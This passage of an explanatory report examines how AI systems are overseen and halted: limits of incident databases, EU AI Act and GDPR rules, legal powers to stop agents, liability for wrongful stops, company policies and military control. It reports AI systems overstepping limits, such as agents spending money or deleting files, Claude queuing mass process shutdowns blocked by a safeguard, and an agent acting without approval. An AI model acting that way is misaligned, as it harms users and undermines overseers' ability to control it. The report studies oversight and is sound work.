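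All 12 kinds appeared at both levels of autonomy, so keeping a person involved does not rule any of them out, though it often changes the damage. A chatbot that goes beyond a request may edit a photograph badly, while an agent may spend money or delete files.

The contrast is largest among failures that people could see but had no time to stop. The system led the work in 54 of these 60 cases, as the timing condition for interrupts would predict. But Wang and colleagues do not draw conclusions from differences in the counts. The incidents span ten years, and those with high autonomy come mostly from the later years, so they also involve newer products and different press coverage.

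People who regained control usually did so from outside the conversation with the system. Yue ended a program on another computer. Wang and colleagues mention a man in Germany whose Alexa speaker started playing loud music at 2 a.m. while he was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and the music stopped only when police entered his flat and unplugged the speaker.

### Why incidents cannot give a failure rate

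A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times people used the system. Incident databases contain only some of the failures, and they do not record how often people used a system without trouble.

Suppose one agent asks for approval and another runs unattended, and each fails seriously once in 10,000 sessions. People use the first for 10 million sessions, which produces 1,000 failures, and the press reports 1 per cent of them. They use the second for 1 million sessions, which produces 100 failures, but the press reports 20 per cent of these because they are more dramatic. The database then holds 10 incidents for the first agent and 20 for the second, although both fail at the same rate.

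The share of failures that becomes public is unknown and probably varies widely. Wang and colleagues expect the databases to overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and stories from the English-language press, and to underrepresent failures that organisations caught internally. Their search also missed relevant records. They checked 280 of the records it had left out and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents in the databases.

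Some failures also become public long after they happen. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed two of the incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Wang and colleagues copied the databases on 17 June 2026, so their study could not include the Medicare breach, which became public in September.

Cases in which a safeguard works are even less visible. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. Incident databases would not normally record this because no harm occurred, so they cannot show what share of dangerous actions a safeguard stops.

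The two databases also leave out most of what a designer would need to compare safeguards. Neither records how much autonomy the system had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether an approval gate existed, or whether anyone could undo the result. So even a complete list of failures would not show whether agents with approval gates fail less often.

Incidents are still good evidence that a particular failure can happen, and one well-documented case is enough to justify checking whether an agent has inherited somebody's access. To estimate how often limits fail, researchers would need the number of sessions under each permission setting and how many of them ended in serious harm. Anthropic's usage data supply part of the first number for Claude Code, but its harm figures cover only sessions its safety systems flagged.

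## What do laws and company rules require?

Companies and users choose most of the limits described so far and can usually loosen them, but laws can make some limits compulsory. The European Union's AI Act has a detailed rule on human oversight, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those used in employment, education, policing and access to essential services. The rule would cover an assistant that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that pays supplier invoices.

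### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a person assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
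- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure"

The warning about automation bias applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations, so the Act treats advisory AI as needing oversight too. But being aware of a bias does not prevent it, and static warnings helped little in the experiments described earlier. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

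The Act also doesn't require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a company might choose an approval gate for one system and monitoring with a stop button for another. The stop must leave the system in "a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define one. Deciding what counts as safe is the hardest part of the design for an agent halted between sending a payment and recording it.

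A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As with paired AI checkers, the second check adds less if both people make the same mistake, as can easily happen with a blurred photograph. EU or national law can also waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

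These requirements do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that amendments adopted in June 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

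### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

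Under European regulators' guidance, a company cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The court found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

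In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Advisory AI can therefore legally count as the decision-maker when people routinely follow its advice, even though it cannot carry out the decision. Oberman's model of reliance similarly implies that an adviser whom somebody always obeys is in effect an agent.

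American courts have been more tolerant of influential advice. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges, when sentencing people, to consider scores from COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, subject to cautionary limits. Perez notes that courts kept using the scores although researchers had documented their inaccuracy and racial skew. From January 2027, a Colorado law will let consumers request human review of some harmful automated decisions, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

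### Can an oversight duty make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and compared what they required of human overseers with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, and that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems because a human check makes those systems look safe. When something goes wrong, the agency or the software company can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

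Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public could then review and reject the plan.

One reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list others, such as keeping a service going when the software fails, treating people with dignity and making somebody accountable. They share much of Green's concern, and warn that a badly designed combination of person and machine can have the weaknesses of both. They propose that lawmakers state what the person is for, then regulate the whole arrangement so that the person can do that job. For example, a hospital might require a doctor to deliver a diagnosis because patients deserve a conversation, even if the doctor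 doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

This reply justifies some human involvement, but it doesn't justify a policy that permits a risky system *because* a person will catch its mistakes. Such a policy needs evidence of how often people catch them. The weak results for approval prompts support Green on this point, although the better approval screens show that poor design is part of the problem. Green's alternative also has a problem, because a test before launch may reveal little about how reviewers will behave after a year of routine approvals.

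Perez concludes instead that a stop need not depend on a person. In some cases it is safest for the machine to halt itself and then call somebody.

### Who may order an agent halted?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. The government used its power over exports because no American law on AI allowed it to halt a system. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

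Perez uses this case to argue that a stop button is of limited use unless the law also settles who may press it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. He examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contained a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those reached a system in operation:

| Law | Who can stop the system | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
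| EU AI Act | The overseer, using the built-in stop; the organisation using the system, which must suspend its own use | The organisation has reason to think that the system presents a risk |
| South Korea's law on intelligent informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies; the recipient may refuse for good cause |
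| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; agencies can also require this | A serious incident |

European authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but they cannot shut it down themselves. The EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from two to fifteen days, which is too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in seconds. The organisation using the system could act sooner, but it often depends on the provider for the information it needs to recognise the danger.

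The Chinese rules that Perez examined regulate AI services, and none sets out how to halt an agent partway through a task. Under measures in force since July 2026, a provider of AI that imitates human interaction must limit or stop the service if it discovers a major security threat, and must keep the records. Regulators can order the provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct a violation. Under non-binding Chinese guidelines from May 2026, providers should also maintain human control and prepare for emergency intervention.

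The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the United States in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model or cut off particular users after a defined incident. Congress has not passed it.

Even a clear legal power over an agent may cover only part of it, because one company may run the model, another the program that turns its output into actions, and a third the servers. If the model company stops the invoice assistant's model, a payment the program has already submitted can still go through. Perez therefore proposes that everyone who controls a part should have to maintain a way of stopping it, and should agree on a joint plan before the agent goes into use. A public agency could then order cloud companies and others to interrupt a specific activity if necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons,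 limit the disruption to other customers, expire soon unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting.

To find out whether missing powers matter in practice, Perez had two AI models classify about 1,400 publicly reported AI incidents. In 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. Institutions such as companies, regulators and courts stopped the system in 209 of the other 241, and automatic cut-offs did so in 32. In 632 of the cases without a stop, one had been possible in principle but something it required was missing, usually legal authority (506 cases).

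This supports new legal powers over AI in general much more than over agents. Among incidents with autonomous systems, the technical means to stop the system were missing in 30 cases and the authority to do so in only five. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. The classification is also uncertain, since the two models initially agreed on only about 60 per cent of judgements about whether a stop was feasible. Perez also counted all harm from deepfakes as a legal gap, which raises the share of legal gaps.

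### Who pays for a wrongful stop?

Suppose a cloud company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a customer's agent is attacking other firms. An attack would cost those firms $1 million, and a mistaken halt would cost the customer $50,000. Halting the agent prevents an expected loss of $100,000 and causes an expected loss of $45,000, so it is worth doing. But if the company has to compensate customers for mistaken halts and owes nothing to the victims of an attack, it will do better to leave the agent running. If it owes nothing in either case, it has little reason to check before halting.

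Perez argues that any law on the subject must say who is liable for a wrongful stop, and finds that existing AI laws do not. He does not propose a rule himself, but his history of older machines suggests a possible one. Anyone may use an emergency control on London's railways, and the law fines only those who do so "without reasonable cause". A similar rule for AI could protect a company that halts an agent on reasonable evidence and make it pay if it acts carelessly. The customer would still bear the $50,000 loss from a reasonable mistake, unless a contract, insurer or public fund covered it.

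A stop can also cause financial losses that continue after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order as too broad, and the government issued a new one with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A regulator can also grant authority in stages. In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with the company Doctronic that let its AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The list excluded riskier drugs, such as painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could renew drugs in that class by itself.

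The design fits the principle that authority should belong to an action and not to a whole system, because the AI must qualify separately for each class. Renewals are also a cautious place to start, as a doctor has already chosen the drug. The main weakness is the small sample. If doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1.2 per cent (3 ÷ 250), or up to 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. If the doctors notice only half of the errors, the limit doubles to 2.4 per cent. A trial of this size can therefore reveal a system that is often wrong, but detecting rare and severe errors requires continued checks after the AI starts to act alone.

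### What companies promise

AI companies' policies for dangerous models mostly concern whether to build or release a model. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 commits it to delaying development or deployment in some circumstances. In its own policy, OpenAI says it will halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. Perez found that neither these two policies nor Google DeepMind's provide for halting a model that is already running.

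OpenAI acted on such a promise in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to learn when and how to interrupt it. Developers must also describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long the change would take to reach every user. That time is the halting time operators need for the timing condition described earlier. Although developers must describe these measures, the standard does not clearly require them to build a way to stop the system.

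Other company documents tell the model how to behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model not to undermine people's legitimate ability to correct it or shut it down, though it may openly disagree. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells agents to stay within a scope agreed with the user, including when to pause for approval. These rules address different failures, since an agent could accept every shutdown and still spend money without asking.

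Rules of this kind shape how a model is trained, so they work only as well as the training does. In OpenAI's own tests, the ChatGPT agent sometimes acted without asking first, so a customer who needs certain actions to wait for approval has to enforce that outside the model.

### Military approval

A British campaign group introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in debates about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, write that the phrase has no agreed definition and is not part of international humanitarian law. They favour three grades of authority based on risk. AI could handle low-risk routine work alone and make proposals under human supervision when the risk is moderate. It would only support a human decision in the riskiest operations, including the use of autonomous weapons.

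The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons was less strict. It called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander can, for example, authorise a ship's defences to fire at incoming missiles automatically.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how human judgement moves away from the moment of action as military AI becomes more autonomous. With advisory systems, a person chooses from options the software has already narrowed. With the most autonomous systems, people exercise control earlier, when they design the system and decide where it may operate. Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University but write in a personal capacity, propose compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, along with auditable records.

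They would require more human involvement when the risk is high and allow more autonomy when time is short. In war, high risk and short time often coincide. A missile that will arrive in 20 seconds leaves no time for careful approval, but firing at an airliner by mistake would be a catastrophe. Commanders can only decide such cases in advance, by limiting where, when and at what the system may fire.
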